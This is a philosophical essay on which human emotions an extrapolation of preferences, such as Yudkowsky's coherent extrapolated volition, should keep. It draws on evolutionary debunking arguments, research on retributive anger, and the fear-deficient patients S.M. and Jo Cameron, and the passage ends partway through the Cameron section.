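# Which human emotions to keep when extrapolating preferences

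## What does it mean to call an emotion scaffolding?

People often want things that they would stop wanting if they knew more or thought for longer. Several theories in ethics, and some proposals for what a powerful AI should aim at, therefore start from people's present preferences and work out what those people would want under improved conditions. This is called extrapolation. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would have asked for it if they had looked in the refrigerator.

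Emotions are harder to deal with than missing facts. What a person wants depends partly on emotional traits, which are lasting tendencies to feel and be moved in certain ways, such as feeling guilty after harming someone. Anyone who imagines an improved version of a person has to decide which of the person's fears, loyalties and resentments to keep. Some of these traits may be scaffolding, meaning that they matter only for what they help bring about, and nothing of value is lost if something else brings it about instead. People may value other traits for their own sake.

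In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man named Fred who decides to kill a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but an inspection of Fred's mind would show that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. Fred also believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, and his wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth. A Fred with less hatred would repudiate the killing and look back on his earlier self with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's "volition", his word for what Fred wants in this deeper sense.

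Few readers will object to the result, but the method needs more defence because it changes the person whose wishes it is supposed to reveal. If we may reduce Fred's hatred and then trust the calmer Fred's judgment, we need a reason not to do the same with his compassion. A Fred without compassion might look back on years spent nursing a sick parent and not understand why he did it.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a designer should build the preference in by extrapolating compassion and leaving out hatred. Some human mind had to judge that compassion is good and hatred bad, and he wants the extrapolation to include that capacity for judgement instead of one designer's verdicts. What justifies removing hatred is therefore Fred's own wish to be rid of it, and he has no such wish about compassion. By the same rule, a man who despised his own pity as weakness, and would go on despising it however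 much he learned, would lose his compassion. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this. He calls it a real possibility that most people, once extrapolated, would not care about niceness, and he thinks it dangerous to tinker with the process to rule that out.

Arbital also describes a person who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness of heart, and who would change course on seeing how much bitterness toward their wearers lay behind the campaign. The page lists greater self-control among the improvements an extrapolation makes, but notes that this leaves open which parts of the self should control which others. In Fred's case, a belief about hatred overrules the hatred. This isn't justified by the fact that his wish to kill collapses once the hatred weakens, since a wish born of compassion would also collapse once the compassion weakened. The two cases differ because Fred's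 wish to be free of hatred survives learning and reflection, and the justification for overruling the hatred depends entirely on this.

### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they agree. He meant it as a starting point from which humanity could choose another arrangement. Four clauses describe the improved conditions under which people would have these wishes.

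The clause "knew more" deals with errors of fact. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in the relevant sense he wants box B. More knowledge can also end an episode of anger without changing the hot temper behind it, for instance when the angry person learns that the other person did nothing wrong.

"Thought faster" covers better reasoning. Suppose someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, they would see a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer that.

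Fred's hatred falls under "were more the people we wished we were", the clause that bears most directly on emotional traits. Yudkowsky distinguishes here between "human", what we are, and "humane", what we, being human, wish we were. The last clause, "had grown up farther together", means the AI can't extrapolate people as if each made every decision alone. It has to model how people change one another, including the social forces that make them kinder.

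The AI should also count only those desires that a person would want it to count, so it could exclude Fred's murderous wish even before modeling a calmer Fred. And it should act only where people's extrapolated wishes support each other. Yudkowsky expected this second condition to weaken hatred in particular. The Catholics and Protestants of Belfast hate each other, so their wishes cancel, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, add up. This works for mutual hatreds between groups of similar strength, but a large majority's hatred of a small minority would hardly cancel at all. The case for discounting that hatred then depends on what the haters wish to become.

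Yudkowsky also grades extrapolations by their distance from the present person. A result is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained, at medium distance if they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He gives long-distance results less power to start things than to stop them. He puts Fred's change of heart at medium distance, but suspects that people who routinely modified their own minds would see it much like Fred's regret over the wrong box.

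### Ends and means

Extrapolation removes Fred's hatred because Fred rejects it. It would remove an emotion that is scaffolding because the emotion has become unnecessary, even if nobody disapproves of it. Explaining this precisely requires distinguishing terminal value from instrumental value. A thing has terminal value (philosophers also say final or intrinsic value) when someone values it for its own sake, and instrumental value when someone values it only because it leads to something else they value.

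The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* explains the difference with a sister who has pneumonia. You want to give her penicillin because you expect it to cure her. If you came to believe that it would kill her, you would work just as hard to keep it away from her. A simple model of choice makes this exact. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

the sum, over all possible outcomes O, of how good each outcome is multiplied by its probability given the action. Let the sister's survival have utility 1 and her death 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and you give her the drug. Penicillin has no utility of its own anywhere in this calculation. All its value comes from the probabilities, and a change of belief about what it does would wipe that value out while leaving the value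 of her life where it was.

In these terms, an emotional trait is scaffolding if it affects only the probabilities. Disgust is a plausible candidate. Kurth (2022), in *Emotion*, describes how a single bout of food poisoning can leave a person revolted by whatever they ate. This revulsion protects against poisons and pathogens, but not accurately. Someone who was actually sick from a stomach bug may give up tuna salad for no reason. A cheap and reliable test for spoiled food would protect people better. But Kurth also notes that people feel disgust at cruelty and betrayal, and a food test would not replace that kind of disgust.

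The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the usual way to find where a chain of reasons ends, which is to keep asking what is good about a thing. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they have what they need; that is good, perhaps, because it pleases them; and eventually the only answer left is that it just is good. Asked what is good about disgust at spoiled food, most people would immediately say that it protects our health. Asked about compassion, some would say that it leads us to help, while others would say that being moved by another's suffering is good in itself.

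Such answers are weak evidence. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel alike as moral beliefs, though the first is clearly a means to the second. It describes sorting one's own values into means and ends as error-prone archaeology. The formula also simplifies the people it models, since Yudkowsky himself says that human psychology does not run on utility functions.

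### The parts of an emotional trait

The question is difficult partly because an emotion has several components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) finds six in a hiker's fear of a grizzly bear, including the raised upper eyelids. For questions of value, four parts are enough: the feeling, the motive, what the emotion is about, and the disposition.

A father sees that his small daughter has swum out too far. His fear includes a feeling, with a pounding heart and strong unpleasantness, and a motive, since it moves him to leave his chair and head for the water. Kurth also separates the object of the emotion, here the girl, from the evaluation involved, here that she is in danger. Finally, the father has a disposition to become afraid when his daughter is at risk, even while she is safe in bed and he feels no fear.

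These parts need not have the same status. The fear is about the daughter's safety, which is a terminal value for the father if anything is. The motive is a means to her safety, so nothing is lost if he sits down again because a lifeguard already has her by the arm. His pounding heart also looks like a means, though an unpleasant one.

A cynic may reply that the father only wants relief from his own fear. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* discusses the same claim about a mother, who supposedly helps her son for the sake of her own happiness. If she dies pushing him out of the path of a truck, the cynic has to say instead that she acted for the feeling of importance she attached to her choice. That confuses what moved her to choose with what she chose, which was for her son to live. The distinction matters for extrapolation because if the father's real end were relief, a sedative or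 a comforting lie would serve him as well as a rescue.

The disposition is the hard part, because one can regard it as only an alarm or as part of caring. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) quotes Stephen Darwall, who holds that caring for someone involves a whole complex of emotions, sensitivities and dispositions. A person who merely desires another's welfare will be frustrated when things go badly, while a person who cares will be sad on the other's behalf. If Darwall is right, a father who could no longer be frightened for his daughter would care about her less, or at least differently, however well he guarded her.

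### Two meanings of "keep"

Keeping an emotion in an extrapolation can mean that the idealized self, the imagined improved person whose wishes are meant to count, still has that emotion. It can also mean that the idealized self thinks future lives would be better with the emotion, whether or not it feels the emotion itself.

An emotion may be worth keeping in people's lives even if a judge should set it aside when making moral judgments. The philosopher Roderick Firth argued in 1951 that ethical statements are about how an all-knowing, disinterested and dispassionate observer would react. He considered giving this observer love and compassion but decided against it. In the passage Campbell quotes, Firth allows that such virtues may make someone a better person, but doubts that they make someone a better moral judge. Parental love shows why one might agree. Suppose a hospital has one dose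 of a drug and two sick children, and the judge is the mother of one of them. She has good reason to set aside her special love for her child while she decides. But if she were comparing a future in which parents love their own children with one in which they feel a mild and equal goodwill toward all children, she could well prefer the future with parental love.

A judge probably cannot do without emotional traits altogether. Richard Henson objected that nothing in Firth's description ensures that the observer would favour happiness over misery, and Campbell responds by making the observer benevolent, with an impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures. Jonathan Harrison complained that Firth was rigging the election by picking the judge's character to get the right verdicts, and the same complaint applies to any such choice of traits. Campbell replies that a theory may openly start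 from our moral judgements when the aim is to revise our concepts. CEV instead avoids the charge by taking the traits from each person's own wishes, but it must then accept whatever those wishes are.

Extrapolation removes the hatred only from the version of Fred who judges. What happens to the living Fred's hatred of Steve depends on the extrapolated wishes, which might be to let him deal with it himself. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would want a small set of background rules rather than to have every life managed.

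A third question is whether the AI itself should have an emotion. Under CEV, the AI must predict how a calmer Fred would react, which does not obviously require it to feel anything about Steve. Yudkowsky criticises plans to give an AI ten moral commandments because it would receive them without the human emotions that give them their commonsense meaning. He proposes that the AI model the people who have those emotions.

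### When a trait is both means and end

A trait can be both a means and an end, so asking which it is can be misleading. Curiosity drives inquiry, and we would know much less without it. Kurth observes that people also admire curiosity and want to see it in one another. In the formula above, an item can have a utility of its own and also raise the probability of other good outcomes.

A trait may even have terminal value because of how it relates to other things. *A Distinction in Value* argues that this is possible for objects. Someone may treasure a ring for its own sake because their grandmother wore it, and would not trade it for an identical one. The father's readiness to fear for his daughter could likewise be valuable for its own sake because she is his daughter.

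This affects how to test for scaffolding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value describes G. E. Moore's method of imagining a thing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. That method suits emotions badly, since in an otherwise empty universe there would be no one to feel compassion for. It is better to leave the world as it is and replace only the trait. For example, a device might alert the father to every danger and get him to the water just as fast, without fear. If nothing of value would then be missing, his fear was scaffolding.

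The test works only if the substitute does everything the fear did. A trait may do more than serve its evolutionary function, the effect on survival and reproduction for which natural selection favoured it. Someone who feels that the calm father has lost something may be responding to the value of the fear itself, or may have noticed something the fear did that the device doesn't do, such as letting the girl see in his face how much she matters to him.

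## Does an emotion's evolutionary origin count against it?

Natural selection presumably favoured fear, love and compassion for their effects on reproduction, but this doesn't show that they are only means. If it did, a good evolutionary account of a trait would be enough to settle the question, and nobody would have to imagine a device that replaces a father's fear and then ask whether something is missing.

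The inference fails because a trait's evolutionary function is different from what a living person cares about. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* uses contraception as an example. Sexual desire exists because it spread genes, yet people invented condoms and feel no instinctive revulsion at them. Someone who wanted sex only as a means to having descendants would see no point in sex with a condom. Until the twentieth century, nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism spreads its genes, including the copies its relatives carry.

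The essay also explains how the difference arose. Eating sugary food in autumn lets an animal store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and produce offspring in summer. Early brains could not work this out, but animals ate apples anyway because they tasted good. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding, rather than treating those rewards as a means to reproduction. Selection had a single criterion, but it left people with many separate desires, including love for their children and a love of learning. Yudkowsky calls these desires "godshatter."

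If you value penicillin as a means of curing your sister, it loses all its value for you once you believe it would kill her. Suppose two parents learn that a hospital swapped their ten-year-old at birth. If they loved the child as a means of spreading their genes, the news should end their love in the same way. Most parents would still love the child, perhaps as a means to something else, such as companionship, but not as a means to reproduction.

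Claims about why selection favoured a trait are often too simple. In *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, Nesse warns against treating organisms as designed machines, which many scientists do without believing in a designer. Emotions have blurred boundaries and, unlike machine parts, several functions each, because they adjust physiology, signalling, thought and behaviour together. Nesse compares them to blues, jazz and rock and roll, which have clear examples but no sharp borders. Anyone who calls an emotion scaffolding because a substitute could perform "its function" has probably overlooked some of its other functions.

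Nesse also thinks that some emotions benefit our genes but harm us, and that research could show when it is best to suppress them. Romantic passion distorts people's judgement in ways they later regret, and intense status striving often makes them unhappy. But Nesse's examples also include parents' joy at their children's success and pain at their children's troubles, which few parents would give up. The case against status striving is that it often makes people unhappy, which they can notice without knowing any biology.

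### The debunking argument

A stronger argument is that evolved emotions are bad evidence about what is valuable. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, introduce it with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobabs are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have produced it wherever baobabs grew. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief or value loses its support because of how it arose. In the evolutionary version, natural selection takes the place of the pill.

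Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form, which one can put like this:

- Causal premise: people believe that something is good or bad, right or wrong, because it seems so to them, and evolution explains why it seems so.
- Epistemic premise: evolution does not track the truth about value.
- Conclusion: people are not justified in holding the belief.

The argument's conclusion is only about justification. If the argument worked against the belief that grief is good in itself, we would lose one reason for counting grief among our terminal values. Grief might still be good in itself, and we would not have shown that it is only a means to something else.

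Many beliefs have strange causes, but that doesn't make them less justified. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx came to his views on alienation because he had an agonizing skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if that is right, a critic still has to answer the reasons Marx gave. The origin of a belief matters most when someone can give no further reasons for it, as when they can only say that helping people just is good. The belief then rests on how things seem to them. Beliefs about terminal value are therefore more vulnerable to debunking than beliefs about means, since we can check whether a means works.

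Kahane admits that the available evolutionary explanations are far less detailed than the causal premise requires. But the argument does not depend on any particular explanation. If a disposition spread through random genetic drift, without helping anyone to reproduce, it would be even more like the result of a coin toss. The argument does require that people have strong innate dispositions toward the beliefs in question.

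Some debunkers challenge all our values. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has deeply shaped human beliefs about value. On her view, anyone who thinks that values are objective must either claim that selection led us toward true beliefs about them, which is scientifically implausible, or admit that most of our evaluative beliefs are probably mistaken. Joyce, in a book published the same year, challenged only morality. He pointed out that biologists can explain the human moral sense without supposing that anything was actually right or wrong in the ancestral environment. Darwin had already remarked that if people had evolved to be more like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

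Local debunking arguments try to discredit some values in order to support others. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, uses one against deontological intuitions, such as the intuition that an act can be wrong even when it has the best consequences. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone onto the track to save five. Greene suggests that they are reacting to hands-on violence, which humans have faced for a very long time, while indirect ways of killing are too recent to arouse an innate response. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) draw on evolution to defend impartiality against egoism, the view that people have reason to promote only their own good.

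A local argument that worked would be very useful for extrapolation, since it would support discarding some emotional traits while keeping others.

### Retributive anger

Many people think that a murderer should suffer even if nobody will be any safer as a result. Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, states this view as a principle, R, that the value of punishing someone does not come only from the consequences. Wiegman argues that anger produces the intuitions behind R and that the evolution of anger makes those intuitions poor evidence for R.

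The argument starts from the difference between choosing an action for its outcome and choosing it in response to something that has already happened. A rat that has learned to press a bar for food presses less once the rat is full, which suggests that it presses to get the food. An angry person may want to hit back for what someone has done even when hitting back will achieve nothing.

Wiegman illustrates this with an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Four anonymous players each received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it in a shared project, which paid every member of the group 0.4 units for each unit invested. Each unit invested therefore cost the investor 0.6 units but left the group better off. If everyone invested everything, each player ended with 32 units. If one player invested nothing and the others invested everything, that player ended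 with 44 and the others with 24 each. By the sixth round, 58.9% of the players were investing nothing.

In another version, players could pay one unit to take three away from someone else. Average investment immediately rose above 12 units, and by the sixth round 38.9% of players were investing all they had. More than 80% punished somebody at least once. They knew they would never meet the same player again, and they punished just as often in the last round, when punishment could not improve any later round. Participants were also asked how angry they would feel if they met someone who had invested 2 units when the others had invested 5, 3 and 7, and 17.4% chose the top of a seven-point scale. For a larger gap, 84% chose five or higher. Because these meetings were imagined, the answers connect anger to the actual punishments only indirectly, and Wiegman claims that the study provides only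 a little evidence.

The study does show how anger could have evolved. Punishing cheats makes cooperation among strangers possible, but the punisher loses something by doing it, so people who weighed only their own immediate gains would rarely do it. An emotion that made punishment feel worthwhile regardless of the loss would overcome this. If that is why people have retributive anger, they feel that punishment has value apart from its consequences because feeling this way had good consequences, and they would feel the same whether or not R were true.

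Wiegman compares this to a version of Pinocchio in which Geppetto builds a scrawny cyborg boy and foresees that other boys will bully him. Geppetto gives the boy a strong urge to resist even when he is bound to lose, so that the bullies will learn to pick on someone else. Pinocchio comes to believe that resisting bullies is valuable in itself. Once he hears about Geppetto's plan, he should stop treating his urge as evidence for that belief. He may still have good reason to act on the urge, because resisting protects him.

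Wiegman argues that the feeling is not evidence for R. He says one thing indicates another only if one produces the other or both have a common source. The value of punishment cannot have produced the feeling if selection would have produced it anyway. The feeling also cannot give punishment a value of its own by deterring people, because punishment deters nobody where few people punish, but any value it had apart from its consequences should remain. Wiegman finds no common source either, since deterrence depends on what follows an act and desert depends on what came before it.

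If the evolutionary story is right, it explains why people stay angry when punishment can do no good, and why they grow angrier as the offence gets worse. It does not show whether anyone deserves to be punished, and Wiegman does not say that we should stop acting on anger. A society might do best to punish people according to what they seem to deserve, simply because this deters crime. Retributive anger would then be worth keeping only until something else deterred crime equally well.

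Deterrence may be only part of what selection favoured, however. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* describes four experiments with 74 Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia and 600 people in the United States. Participants wanted victims repaid in the kind of thing they had lost. They also wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more, which is hard to explain if the feeling is only about deterrence. They wanted a penalty on top of repayment, and a higher one for repeated and intentional offences. These present-day judgements are indirect evidence about the past. They do not defend R against Wiegman's argument, which covers good consequences of every kind, including repaying a victim. They do suggest that even a perfect deterrent would not serve all of anger's functions.

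Someone who believes in deserved punishment can answer that the argument applies only to the extent that anger produces the intuition. A judge may feel calm, or even sorry for the defendant, and still think the defendant deserves prison. But if the judge learned this view from a tradition that angry people created, it may have the same defect. Similarly, Kahane argues that Kant's categorical imperative could independently support such an intuition, but not if people accept the principle because it fits their intuitions.

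Believers in desert have a better answer to the claim that anger and desert have no common source. They can say that wrongdoing is the source of both. Cheating makes people angry and also makes the cheat deserve punishment, so anger picks out the right people even though selection favoured it for other reasons. This assumes that cheats deserve punishment, which is the belief in dispute. But Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, notes that if we ruled out all such assumptions, we could not show that perception or mathematics is reliable either, because doing so means assuming some perceptual or mathematical beliefs. I would add that this answer gives people who were already unsure about desert no reason to believe in it, and there seem to be many such people. Hanna (2018), in *Hitting Retributivism Where It Hurts*, presents evidence that many people's intuitions conflict with the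 view that getting what one deserves is good in itself.

Because the argument is about punishing, it also doesn't apply to much of anger. A woman who is angry on behalf of a humiliated friend may not want anyone to suffer. Her anger may matter to both of them as a form of loyalty, and the case against R is no reason for either of them to value it less.

### What spares compassion?

Concern for others has an evolutionary explanation too. Greene writes that we evolved to see saving a drowning child as good without having to reason it out. If an evolutionary origin counts against anger, it may also count against compassion.

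Wiegman's argument separates retributive anger from compassion to some extent. Retributive anger makes people value an act because of what came before it, whereas compassion for the drowning child makes them value an outcome, the child's survival. Deterrence and desert are unrelated by definition, but survival may be part of what makes a life go well, so selection for survival could have led people toward something that really is good. The argument would also apply to the conviction that keeping promises has value whatever the consequences, if that conviction evolved in the same way as retributive anger. Wiegman thinks one has to make the case separately for each emotion and principle.

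Street's global argument makes no such exception, and Kahane doubts that local debunkers can avoid it. Greene asks whether we can in good conscience ignore distant children only because evolution happened to leave us unmoved by their plight. Kahane replies that an egoist could just as well ask why we should make sacrifices for anyone only because evolution happened to leave us moved. We cannot determine from the evolutionary facts whether to care about everyone or about no one.

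Singer answers that evolution does not explain universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) expect selection to produce concern for oneself, one's kin, partners in cooperation and the members of a small group, typically of no more than 200, but not for strangers who will never return the favour. They conclude that people probably grasp universal benevolence by reason, and call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

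Kahane objects that extending a concern by reasoning makes it no better justified than it was at the start. Suppose a man spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard, and a critic tells him that his backyard is nothing special and he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, the critic's advice improves nothing. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for the people near us, extending that concern to everyone by reasoning does not justify it.

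Universal benevolence also gives no guidance until we know what is good for people, and the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by evolution. Street observes that a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied in 2012 that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, none is at a disadvantage. Kahane compares them to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, then learn that they all admire him because they were brainwashed. They should stop believing that he is great rather than resume their disagreement. And if reason can independently confirm that pain is bad, others can claim that it confirms their special duties to their own children.

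Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, adds that selection would not favour pure egoism either, but something closer to the rule in J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Singer and de Lazari-Radek have the fair reply that looking after oneself usually raises reproductive fitness and helping strangers usually lowers it. Crisp has since become more suspicious of self-interest, but mainly for other reasons. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give up their own good for others. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful, a judgement about the two ways of living that relies little on biology.

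An extrapolation that removed every trait with an evolutionary explanation would remove far more than anger, including parental love and the aversion to pain. Kahane suggests that the ideals most likely to survive would be ones like ascetic contemplation, celibate communion with God, or a Nietzschean perfectionism that might even revel in pain. Few people would recognise such an idealized self as an improved version of themselves.

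### If value depends on our attitudes

The argument so far assumes that there is a truth about value that our intuitions can get right or wrong. Kahane (2011) points out that debunkers in ethics usually overlook this assumption. If our deepest concerns are what make things valuable, there is no independent fact for them to fail to track, and the epistemic premise loses its force. Oddly, people might then have to give up a moral belief merely because they changed their minds about whether morality is objective.

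This is directly relevant to coherent extrapolated volition, which excludes Fred's hatred because Fred rejects it, whether or not hatred involves a mistake about some moral fact.

Street accepts this result because her target is the belief in objective values. She argues that values are not objective, because if they were, our evolutionary history would leave us with no moral knowledge, and we do have some. She instead defends constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from the attitudes people actually have. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. If our history had been different, we might have had different table manners, but nobody thinks this makes our present manners mistaken. Joyce, by contrast, thinks that moral claims do purport to be objective, and suggests that we keep them as a useful fiction.

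Dale and Saad doubt that such views are safe from debunking. Constructivism is itself a claim about what morality is, and its truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, so evolution may have misled us about it too. This is a reason to be less confident in constructivism, but it does not help us choose between anger and love. They also note that many philosophers who ground morality in attitudes still want to say that people make moral mistakes and moral progress. The more closely their theories resemble objective morality, the more these philosophers have to explain why the debunking argument does not apply to those theories.

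Their most important point for emotional traits is about a person who believes wasting food is always wrong. If constructivism is true and fully informed reflection would lead the person to drop this belief, partly because of certain facts about how it evolved, then evidence of those facts is evidence against the belief by the person's own standards. The example works, but it gives evolution a different role. The belief's history counts against it because reflection on this person's attitudes would give that history weight, and the same history might not count against the belief for someone with other attitudes.

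### When origin matters

Suppose a man steals Anna's savings and she wants him to go to prison. She may want this because she believes he objectively deserves it, in which case her wish depends on a belief, much as the wish to give penicillin did. Wiegman's argument can then weaken the wish by removing her grounds for the belief, though she might still want him in prison.

If she does, learning where her anger came from gives her no reason to change unless she cares about the origins of her emotions. Some people do. Anna may think of herself as fair-minded, dislike the idea that she is carrying out an old strategy for deterring cheats, and wish the anger influenced her less. An extrapolation should respect that wish if it asks what she would want were she more the person she wished to be. Her sister may learn the same thing, not mind, and stay angry. Dale and Saad also describe less direct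 ways an emotion's origin could matter. People may want their values to reflect the best available evidence, or to defer to experts who would take evolutionary origins into account.

A machine that acted on these wishes would need a limit on which feelings it discounted. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to discount prejudice against other species because the prejudice grew out of tribal feeling. The AI might then discount people's beliefs about the importance of friends and family, which have some of the same roots. Most people who would gladly lose the prejudice would be horrified to lose the attachments. Since the two share much of their history, the difference lies in what people think of each.

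## Is fear worth keeping for anything but safety?

Fear is probably the emotion that seems most like something worth keeping only while it is useful. It is unpleasant, its use is obvious, and people often feel it when it can do them no good. Kurth describes the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass platform 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Some visitors are terrified even though they know the platform is safe. Their fear doesn't come from a factual mistake, so an extrapolation that only gave them more knowledge would not remove it. Most of them would presumably be glad to lose it during the visit.

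### Why there are so many false alarms

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why needless fear is so common. Suppose a noise in the grass might be a lion. Running away has a cost, C_R, and Nesse assumes that it gives complete protection. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and a much larger amount, C_D, if there is one. If p is the probability of a lion, staying costs p × C_D on average, so running is the better choice whenever

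p > C_R / C_D.

If running uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equal to losing 10,000, an animal should run once the probability of an attack reaches 1 in 100. At 2 in 100, staying loses 200 calories on average, twice as many as running uses. An animal that follows this rule will run from a kind of noise that turns out to be harmless 99 times in 100, and its fear is working properly when it does. Nesse compares this to a smoke detector, whose false alarms people accept because a missed fire would be a catastrophe.

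If an animal flees whenever the chance of a lion is at least 1 in 100, fewer than 99% of its flights will be false alarms, because some noises are much stronger signs of a lion. The threshold also depends on how the harm from fleeing compares with the harm from staying. Nesse and Ellsworth's *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders* gives an example in which panic uses 200 kilocalories and failing to panic near a predator does harm equivalent to losing 200,000, so panic is worthwhile when the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. If running prevented only half the damage, the threshold in the lion example would double to 2 in 100.

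Discarding a fear merely because most episodes of it are groundless would therefore be a mistake. But in this calculation fear has value only through its effects, like penicillin for the sister with pneumonia. Nesse adds that better information would allow fewer false alarms without any loss of safety, and a perfect lion detector would make them unnecessary. A learning machine might get similar protection from a numerical penalty for danger, whether or not it felt anything.

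Nesse's calculation, however, counts only effects on survival and reproduction. A person who also counts how bad panic feels has a reason to want a higher threshold for it than the one selection produced. The calculation also cannot show that people value fear only for safety, since an emotion's evolutionary function does not determine what people care about. People who live with very little fear provide a more direct test of that claim.

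### Patient S.M.

An American woman known as S.M. lost her amygdala, an almond-shaped structure on each side of the brain, to the rare Urbach-Wiethe disease. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten her when she was 44. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes, but in a pet shop she held one for more than three minutes and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She also asked 15 times to touch a larger snake, although the staff warned her that it could bite. She led five strangers through a haunted house, rated her fear at 0 throughout, and startled an actor dressed as a monster by poking the actor in the head. Ten frightening film clips excited her but caused little or no fear, though she remarked that most people would find them scary.

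The researchers also gave her eight fear questionnaires several times over three years, and she scored near the bottom every time. For three months, she used a handheld computer three times a day to rate how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions. Over 156 sets of ratings, she consistently gave the lowest score to only six words: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. She reported anger, sadness, happiness and the other basic emotions at various strengths. Healthy people did not keep the same diary, so nobody can say how unusual her ratings were.

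Her fearlessness has been dangerous. Attackers have threatened her with knives and guns, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. In one incident, which the Durango Herald retells from a radio interview, a man on a park bench called her over, seized her shirt and held a knife to her throat. She told him to go ahead and cut her. He let her go, and she walked home and did not call the police. She knows what can kill a person, but she has to work out that she is in danger when other people would react at once. Feinstein and colleagues say that she has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid them. She also lives in a poor, high-crime neighbourhood, and the same trait might have harmed her much less elsewhere.

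All this shows how useful fear is, but not that it has terminal value, because S.M. lost her fear without gaining a substitute for it. The imaginary father in the first section had one, a device that warned him whenever his daughter was in danger. To find out whether fear matters apart from safety, we have to ask what else is missing from S.M.'s life.

S.M.'s intelligence, memory and language are normal. The attacks made her upset and angry, but she doesn't seem to have had the lasting distress that many survivors suffer. The psychologist Barrett notes in *Patient SM* that she will go out in a storm to help a frightened friend and calls the police when other people are in danger. She has had trouble keeping long-term relationships, which distresses her. A lack of fear may be part of the reason, but Barrett points out that her brain is abnormal outside the amygdala too, including in part of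 the frontal lobe.

S.M. can still be afraid. *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (University of Iowa, 2013) describes an experiment in which she and two other women with amygdala damage took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. S.M. cried for help within seconds. None of the three women had been afraid beforehand, whereas many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat as the test approached. *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues, 2016) reports that the other two women, who are identical twins, both became anxious when they were later injected with a drug that acts like adrenaline, and one had a panic attack.

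S.M. has therefore lost most of her fear of things in the outside world but can still feel terror. Even that loss may be less complete than it looks. Barrett reports that S.M. worries, obeys the law to stay out of trouble, and avoids the dentist because of past pain. Amygdala damage may also affect more than fear. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a review article, describes patients with damage to one part of the amygdala who were less generous than healthy people, especially toward people they were not close to. If S.M.'s life lacks something valuable, her loss of fear is only one possible explanation.

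### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, has little fear for a different reason. Researchers began to study her after she had a painful hand operation at 66 and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she has a common variant of a gene called FAAH and is also missing a stretch of DNA near it. The gene produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average of four other people.

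*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that a similar deletion in cultured human cells reduced the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. This helps explain her high anandamide levels, but an experiment on cultured cells can't show whether the deletion affects temperament. Studies in mice and studies of the common FAAH variant link a less active enzyme to less anxious behaviour.

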